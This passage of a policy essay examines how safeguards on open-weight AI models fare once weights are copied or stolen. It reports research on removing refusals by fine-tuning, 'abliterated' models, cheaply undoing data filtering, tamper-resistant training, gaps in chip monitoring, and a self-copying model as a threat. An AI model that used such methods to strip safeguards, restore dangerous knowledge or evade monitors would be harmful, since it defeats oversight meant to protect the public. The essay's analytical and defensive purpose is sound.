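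A ban by both the United States and China would achieve far more. For 2025, Stanford University counted 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and no more than eight from any other country, according to the National Law Review. The French company Mistral is the only developer outside the two countries that people regularly describe as close to the frontier. If Mistral were a year behind, a joint ban would delay the next open model by about nine months, and the next step would be to ask France to join the ban.

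## Which safeguards survive after the weights are out?

Delaying the next open model does not affect the copies people already have. Most of the safeguards that AI companies use run on the companies' own servers, so those copies have only the limits that the developer built into the weights.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run Kimi K3 on their own machine, Moonshot would not have seen what they were doing and would have had no account to ban.

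Many developers also run a filter, often a smaller model that reads questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A developer can publish its filter along with the weights, but users don't have to turn it on.

| Safeguard | Where it acts | After the weights leave |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans, usage monitoring, structured access | The developer's service | Ends |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer's service | Ends, unless the holder chooses to run one |
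| Refusal training | The weights | Lasts until someone fine-tunes it away |
| Filtered training data | The weights | Lasts until someone supplies what is missing |
| Training against tampering | The weights | Lasts against weak attempts |
| Weights tied to particular hardware | The weights and the chip | Would last as long as the key stayed secret |
| DNA screening, software patching | The outside world | Unaffected |

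After a theft, the developer can still check and ban its ordinary customers. It has lost control only of the thief's copy and any further copies the thief makes.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of this training remain in the weights after they are stolen or released. But the training mostly changes how a model responds without removing the underlying knowledge, so further fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again.

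Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters in *TamperBench*. They altered each model in nine ways, two of them meant to be harmless, and searched for the settings that most weakened its refusals. They counted a result only if the altered model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of general knowledge. They then graded its answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of change. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were no more resistant. Even the fine-tuning meant to be harmless weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may remove safeguards by accident.

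These scores show that a model will try to help, not that its help would work, because a convincing answer can still be wrong. But getting a model without refusals takes no skill. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", a word for models whose refusals someone has removed, though some are probably the same model in different formats. Refusal training still stops people who use a model as released, but it can't stop anyone willing to search for an altered version.

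### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can remove dangerous material before training, so the model never learns it and can't reveal it. This safeguard survives theft or release because every copy of the model has the same gaps in its knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch to test this. They made a list of terms common in biology papers relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small model that decided which were harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

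The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the removed biology, they did no better than chance when they evaluated each answer without being shown the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Those added safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

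However, 305 million tokens is less than 0.1 per cent of the text the models were trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats that amount as enough to restore the lost ability, and estimates that one such run costs about $50 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material is harder to get. The biology papers and test questions they used came from a project that cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

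That obstacle disappears when the material is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at viral proteins but left them about as good at others, and the difference grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. These tests measure skill at prediction, and nobody has worked out how much that skill would help someone make a weapon.

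As model size increased 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost of undoing the filter increased between 30-fold and 80-fold. If it kept rising at that rate and language models behaved the same way, undoing a filter on Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters for each word, would take roughly $3,000 to $15,000 of chip time, though its holder would have to rent hundreds of chips at once. This is a very crude extrapolation. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a well-funded group could afford $15,000.

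Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences held when fine-tuning and supplied passages were used together. The weakness matters less when a person has to find the right passage, because they could often just read it, and more when the model can search thousands of papers and combine what they say.

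Newer safeguards may cost more to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during training, trained the model not to predict such text. Undoing this in a 1-billion-parameter model took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone. If the same factor applied to O'Brien's models, the $50 run would cost $1,000, which a criminal group could easily pay.

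A developer also has to find the dangerous material among hundreds of millions of documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network, which the developer then deletes. Methods of this kind can still work when the developer has identified only half the harmful examples. They can also produce two models from one training run, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar division for closed models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). But the developer then has the full model on its disks, and a thief would take that one.

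Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It also looks unpromising against hacking, because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming ability, which developers want their models to have.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Another approach is to make the weights themselves hard to alter. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR, which practises against simulated attackers. In each round, the software makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy to bring back the forbidden knowledge, and measures how well this worked. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. The aim is to find weights *θ* that minimise

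*a* · E[*R*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *G*(*θ*)

where attack(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack, *R* is high if the attack succeeded, E is the average over different attacks, and *G* is high if the model has got worse at ordinary tasks. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much ability the developer will give up for resistance.

How well the model resisted fine-tuning depended on the choice of *R*. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it resisted only the first few steps. Rewarding it for staying uncertain about the forbidden material worked for the whole simulated attack.

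The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, and 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would get 25%.

| Version of the model | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Best earlier method | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 |
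| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

This greatly improved resistance but lowered the general knowledge score by more than 12 points. TAR was already weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that its training had not included.

Later tests were much less favourable. Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored about 18 per cent on a harder knowledge test, compared with 45 for the undefended model. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, but part came from not following the required answer format. After the most damaging attack, the TAR model's score for harmful answers was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. They also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. These tests measured refusals, so they don't directly repeat the biosecurity experiment.

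Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and very little harmful text. In the best case, the score for harmful answers fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might stop a careless attacker, or keep an honest company from removing safeguards by accident. But a developer must choose a defence before release, and attackers can then try new methods on it for years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes a readiness rating of "low", which means that no working prototype exists.

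### Tying weights to hardware

A developer could encrypt the weights and keep the key inside particular chips, so that the file would be useless on any other machine. It could also scramble the individual parameters in a way that only a key holder can reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions one such scheme, Deep-Lock, which could let only authorised users modify a model.

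If models could be made to run only on specific hardware, weights would be more like chips. A thief would have to steal the right machine as well as the file, and the machine's owner could restrict access to it and would soon notice if it were gone. But *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also rates hardware-specific models "low" in readiness, and they have not been tested in large experiments comparable to those on filtering and TAR.

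The closest evidence comes from the secure areas that chipmakers build into processors to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. In October 2025, researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. A state that had stolen or bought the right machine could spend far more. One success would be enough, because the thief could then save an unlocked copy of the model that runs anywhere.

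Hardware locks therefore mainly defend against remote theft, where the thief never touches the machine. They are of little use in an open release, because its purpose is to let people run the model on their own hardware.

### Staged and tiered release

A developer that can't make published weights safe can still control when it releases them and to whom. In a staged release, it starts with a few users and adds more as evidence accumulates that the model is safe. In a tiered release, different groups get different kinds of access, and some may never get the weights.

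Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open, but would give a model that crossed a danger threshold only to researchers who had proved who they were, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the file. They want government AI institutes to develop the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

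Sending weights to approved researchers is the weak part of this plan, since that is how LLaMA leaked in 2023. If 200 laboratories each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one leaks them is 87 per cent. A sandbox avoids this problem, though it can't support every kind of research.

The other difficulty is that a rival may release the weights of a similar model. In 2025, Anthropic treated its Opus 4 model as one that might help people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined public benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure that risk, but anyone who wanted a model of about the same general ability could get one whatever Anthropic did.

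If a developer withholds a model for a year but a rival publishes an equivalent one after four months, the wait delays public access by only four months. In 2019, OpenAI feared misuse of GPT-2, so it released larger and larger versions over nine months. Two graduate students released their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2 in August, so withholding the full version until November did almost nothing to limit public access to such a model.

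Staging can still be useful when a rival is close behind, because outsiders can test the model before the irreversible step of releasing the weights, and what they learn applies to the rival's model too. Kimi K3 in effect had a very short stage like this, during which the British and American testers published their results. But Moonshot had already promised a release date for the weights, and a stage is much less useful if a bad result can't stop the next stage. OpenAI came closer to a real test of staging in 2025, when it delayed its planned open-weight model and cited safety concerns. The delay was still voluntary, under the company's own rules and without outside oversight.

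Staged release matters most when a model is more capable than any that people can already download. Publishing a weaker model at once would add little danger.

### Defences outside the model

Some defences work regardless of which model an attacker uses or how they got it. A person who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence on a computer needs physical DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Suppliers can withhold DNA, as they can uranium, so refusing an order can stop someone who already has all the advice a model can give.

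Screening has long been voluntary in most countries, and not every supplier does it. It also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software failed to recognise many of them. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

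The main defence against computer attacks is to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. The same models that help intruders can find these flaws, so it matters who gets access first. Suppose that organisations with good security staff install half of the outstanding repairs every two months. If they get a model four months before attackers do, a quarter of the flaws will still be open when the attacks begin. With a seven-month lead, only 9 per cent will be. For organisations that take a year to install half, the figures are 79 and 67 per cent. The extra three months help both groups, but the slower organisations remain badly exposed.

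Giving defenders early access is one way to create such a lead, and a staged release could start with them. Closed models don't always serve defenders well. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models in July after safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged some of its investigation as an attack, according to CBS News. Defenders and intruders ask similar questions, which makes it hard for a filter to tell them apart, so the developer needs to know who is asking. The companies that signed the July letter on open weights argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that open models help people find and repair flaws. Amodei replied that open weights seem at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

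### How much do models help novices in the laboratory?

The value of stopping dangerous advice depends on how much the advice helps. The best evidence on this for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together represent much of the work of producing a virus in a laboratory. They were assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

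Only 5.2 per cent of people with AI and 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

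The percentages for the full sequence correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. The results show that models of that time did not turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks, but the numbers are too small to rule out an increase that would matter if thousands of people tried. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills novices lack and may gain more from expert advice.

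The trial can't show what the best models of late 2026 would do, because they are much more capable and people have had more practice using them. By October 2026, nobody had published a comparable trial with newer models. The existing trial is more informative about older open-weight models, because the best of these roughly matched the general ability of mid-2025 closed models in early 2026. A novice who downloads one of them probably gets modest help, unless the model is much better or worse at biology than its general scores suggest.

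Repeating the trial with current models would be expensive but very useful, especially if one group used a filtered model. So far, filtering has mostly lowered scores on written tests. If the group with the filtered model did no better than people with only the internet, filtering would also have removed help that matters in a real laboratory.

### When does a delay give defences enough time?

People who want developers to wait before releasing weights often argue that society can use the time to prepare. Suppose a defence takes *T* months to build and install, counting from when defenders learn of a new ability, and attackers get the ability after *L* months. People are then exposed for

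max(0, *T* − *L*)

months. If a software repair takes six months and attackers arrive after four, there are two months of exposure, and a further three-month delay removes them entirely. If a defence takes two years, the same delay reduces the exposure from 20 months to 17. This is still worth having, but most of the danger remains.

The calculation assumes that somebody is working on the defence during the delay. If a government starts only after the first attack, a later release delays both the attack and the response, so the period of exposure is just as long. The delay then postpones the harm but does little to reduce it.

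Biology is the hardest case because work on some defences can't start until someone identifies the pathogen. Companies took about eleven months to go from the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus to the first authorised vaccine, which was unusually fast, but delaying a model's release would not have let them start sooner. A delay can help with defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as compulsory DNA screening, stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air. Those take years and public money, but the open-weight lag is currently only months.

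## Should dangerous models be stopped before they are trained?

Nobody can steal or download a model that was never trained. Copying can therefore also be a reason to make upstream controls far stricter, although the bypass argument treats it as a reason to doubt them. If the world can't contain a certain kind of model once it exists, governments could try to stop everyone from training one, including the careful developers whose models others would copy.

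### What would governments prohibit?

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause catastrophic harm itself, if it can substantially help develop another model that can, or if someone could modify it to do either. So a model that refuses every dangerous request on its developer's servers still counts if fine-tuning would change that.

Under Barnett's plan, governments would agree to ban training runs above a set amount of computation. Owners of AI chips would move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres, and governments would track new chips from the factory to make sure they went there too. Governments would also restrict research that could undermine the threshold, such as work on making training more efficient or spreading it over many small sites. Each country would let the others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models,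 which Barnett assumes are not catastrophically dangerous.

Training is a better target for controls than use because it needs far more computing. The 20 H100s that can hold Kimi K3 would take roughly 400 years to do 10^26 operations, if each did 4 × 10^14 a second. If an inspector overlooked those chips, someone could use them to run a stolen model, but not to train a frontier model.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks a state that refuses inspections could later agree to them, while the spread of untracked chips would be difficult to undo. He rates developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, along with releasing a model that can find new computers and copy itself onto them without human help. A RAND report he cites considers last resorts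 against such a model, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics on the ground with electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against pulses.

Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement of this kind. The institute has also produced much of the technical work on how countries could check compliance. Most of the detailed case for stopping models early comes from people who already favour doing so.

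### Why can't a developer prove that it has deleted a model?

Developing a model is nearly as hard to reverse as releasing it, because a developer who deletes the file will struggle to convince anyone else that no copies remain. An inspector can confirm that one disk is blank, but not that there is no other disk. Nuclear inspectors can check whether any uranium is missing, but copying a file uses nothing up, so there is no total to check the copies against.

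A developer could keep tamper-proof logs of its training run, but Barnett points out that someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack. The attacker infers what a chip is processing from physical traces, such as its power use, so the logs might show nothing unusual. The developer is best placed to carry out such an attack because it controls the building and the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

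Suppose two rival states both honestly intend to delete their most dangerous models, but each thinks there is a one in five chance that the other will keep a copy. Each then has a reason to keep one too.

If only a few people outside the developer have received the weights, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. But the authorities would have the same trouble showing that they had found every copy.

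### Can monitors watch every copy?

Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control inference. They could look for prohibited work, such as weapon design or AI research, or make sure chips run only approved models. Scher thinks a list of approved models would be safer than a list of banned ones, because testers can't currently show that a model is unable to do something. The closest precedent, the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, has a poor record.

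Either method covers only the chips that someone is monitoring. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and inspectors find 99 per cent of them. The 10,000 missing chips could run 500 copies of K3, even if they were scattered in groups of twenty, which would make training a frontier model on them very difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes leaving consumer computers alone if possible, but warns that this may not work if sufficiently advanced models have already spread.

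There is also less time to respond. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that inspectors must discover a violation early enough for other states to stop it. If discovery takes *D* months, stopping the project takes *R*, and the violator needs *B* to gain what it wants, the system works only when

*D* + *R* < *B*

A secret training project may need a year or more to gather chips and train a model, while someone who has the weights and a suitable machine could start using the model the same day.

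### Approval before training

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat that contained a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people died. The next year Congress made companies submit evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. *Certified Safe* uses this history to argue for similar approval of AI models. The argument is stronger for open-weight models than for medicines, because inspectors couldn't recover the weights once they were released.

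Approval before sale is too late if someone steals the model during development. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes a Training Authorization for training runs above a high compute threshold. A company would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how its abilities would develop, and show the regulator its safety and security measures. During supervised training, the company and the regulator would agree on the requirements the finished model had to meet before anyone could use it.

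This protects against theft only as well as the required security does. *Certified Safe* accepts RAND's warning that even heavy spending may not keep out the most capable states. A regulator that took the warning seriously would have to refuse permission for any model too dangerous for a rival state to have, which is close to Barnett's prohibition. For less dangerous models, it could require only enough security to stop criminals.

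*Certified Safe* suggests that the system might at first cover only sales, and that approval before training could be added when models become more attractive to thieves. Starting with sales would be easier to introduce, but the regulator would have to recognise when models had become worth stealing before thieves did. A company could also falsify its test results or secretly use an unapproved model internally. A national regulator has no power over foreign developers, so covering them would require regulators in their own countries or an international agreement.

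### How could countries check on each other?

Some checks need no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Later, servers around the world could estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to their signals. A signal in a fibre cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and someone who extracted the key could make a device elsewhere answer in the chip's place.

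Another idea is to let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model. At two bytes per parameter, one update to K3 would be 5.6 terabytes and take 65 days to send at one megabyte a second. The same link could still carry a busy service's answers, because text takes up little space. Newer training methods exchange smaller updates less often, so the limit would have to be strict. It also wouldn't prevent people from running a copied model, since the 128 chips could hold six copies of K3.

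The table gives the readiness ratings from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. "High" means no technological obstacle remains, and "medium" means real use would still take significant work.

| Tool | Readiness in 2025 | Use against someone who already has a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Narrows down where large numbers of copies could run |
| Visiting data centres | High | Covers only the sites inspectors know about |
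| Location checks built into chips | Low | Could expose smuggled chips, but not older ones without the feature |
| Monitoring built into chips | Low | Could detect or block the model on chips that have it |
| Chips that can only do inference | Medium | None, because inference is what the holder wants |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low | Necessary if the model is small enough to run on them |

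A secret project would try to avoid all of these, so Scher considers whistleblowers and spies the best way to find one. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The treaty against chemical weapons lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, though none has yet done so. Scher also proposes that inspectors review the code of training runs in large data centres. A secret team that invented a better method on a few hidden chips might then be unable to use it on the clusters where it would matter most.

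### Thresholds wear out

A limit on computation becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a standard knowledge test. At the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, it would take about five and a half years of progress to shorten the 400-year training run on 20 chips to one year. At the highest rate, it would take about 18 months.

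Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to find and monitor ever smaller clusters, so the plan also restricts research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10 per cent would stretch the five and a half years to 55, and the 18 months to about 15 years. Progress might slow less than that, because much useful research needs few chips and AI systems may take over the work of researchers who stop.

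*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a blunter alternative, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. Rival states could check whether a chip factory was operating much more easily than what millions of chips were doing. The pause might delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough. But it would also deprive hospitals and weather forecasters of new chips, and existing chips could still run copied models.

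### Can a regulator recognise danger in advance?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run has no finished model to test. According to Scher, researchers still have little basis for predicting a model's abilities from the data and computing used to train it. Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 32 steps, like the one in the test of K3, and each step succeeds or fails independently. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 95 per cent it succeeds in 19 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent in 72 per cent. A regulator that measured success on the individual steps might predict the jump, but only for attacks it had thought of testing.

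*Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities at intervals during training. A regulator could then stop a run if the model showed signs of dangerous abilities, but the saved version that showed them might already be worth stealing. To avoid this, the regulator would have to stop runs well before the models became dangerous, and so would block some models that would have been harmless.

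Barnett replies that uncertainty is a reason to act early, because nobody can identify the point of no return before passing it. He is right that acting too early is the easier mistake to correct, since a government can lift a ban but can't recall a model. But a government that followed this reasoning alone would never allow a more capable model, whatever good it might do. People could keep using existing models, but a ban would still give up medical research and software repairs that only better models could provide. Enforcing it would also require extensive surveillance, which Scher warns a government could use for political repression.

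For now, Barnett recommends much milder measures. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, offer small customers rented computing instead of their own chips, and require developers to report dangerous abilities. These measures would make a later ban possible without committing anyone to it. They also become harder to introduce as chips spread and more of the economy depends on AI.

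### Would rivals accept limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. None of the three treaties that might look like exceptions meets all of these conditions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, but it has no verification system, and the great powers had nuclear weapons instead. The Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, which were easy to detect and seemed to have little military value. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look practical.

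Barnett's counterexample is START, the treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. START is a good precedent for inspections but a weaker one for giving up a technology, because extra warheads had little value by then, while the value of better AI may still be rising.

A better reply is that catastrophically dangerous AI might harm the state that built it. Biological weapons had limited military value partly because they could infect the user's own side. If leaders saw uncontrollable AI the same way, they would lose less by giving it up. But they would have to believe in the danger before an accident proved it, and a state confident that it could control its models would still be tempted to cheat. Private companies also do most of the leading AI research, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments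 would accept limits on companies more readily than on their own armed forces, though the researchers don't expect governments to stay so uninvolved in AI research for long.

They also warn that a cap could hold back the leaders and keep several competitors level, so that many of them would be close to a breakthrough if the agreement collapsed.

Giving an international body sole control of the most advanced computing could reduce this danger. An American government report proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946, after concluding that inspections alone could not provide security. Inspectors would only have to look for large computing clusters outside the body's control, without judging how each country used its own clusters. But the 1946 plan failed, and any dangerous model the body trained would still be a file that someone could steal.

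### Threatening to sabotage rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it. They rely on deterrence instead. If a state seemed likely to gain overwhelming power through AI, or to lose control of it, a rival would disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

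A rival could start by spying on the project and getting insiders to sabotage the training run. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually missile strikes. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long and would not stop hackers or insiders. To avoid a wider war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to say in advance what they would attack, build large data centres far from cities, and allow enough inspection to prevent attacks on ordinary commercial services.

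Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's approach has more in common with Barnett's than it first seems. Barnett accepts that a treaty might need military force behind it in extreme cases, and countries that rely on sabotage need much of the information that treaty inspectors would collect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps to hide an attack. But hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent, because a developer that blames a faulty chip doesn't learn what its rival will tolerate.

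After a model has been copied, sabotage can still limit its large-scale use. A state that stole a powerful model would need large data centres to run it throughout its economy or train a better one, and rivals could threaten those data centres. They could do little about a copy running on twenty chips in a basement. The proposal's own example of how a conflict might escalate includes stealing a rival's weights as a covert measure, which creates another copy that someone has to guard.

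If a model's weights are public, there is no single project to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise this, and think publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a superpower stealing it. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that are as capable as expert virologists. Such a ban would have to take effect before release, so here their strategy also depends on prevention.

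### Accepting the spread and governing uses

Governments could instead let capable models spread and regulate what people do with them. This avoids the drawbacks of a ban, and nobody has to predict anything about a model before it exists. National rules can work well where most of the harm stays in the country that permits it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use privacy as an example, since France can protect its citizens even if the United States does not. National rules work badly when a country gains by having weaker rules than its rivals, or when the harm crosses borders.

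The approach still works on some actors after a model has been copied, because it doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. Courts can still punish a hospital, bank or software company that downloads a model and misuses it. States that all have a model can also agree on how their armed forces may use it, as some states have made commitments about the first use of weapons of mass destruction.

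Criminals in a country that protects them have much less to fear from such rules. Supporters of letting models spread sometimes answer that AI helps defenders more than attackers, so misuse will do limited damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that AI helps attackers more when it comes to biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. If they are right, governing how models are used can work only when defences such as DNA screening stop the attack itself.
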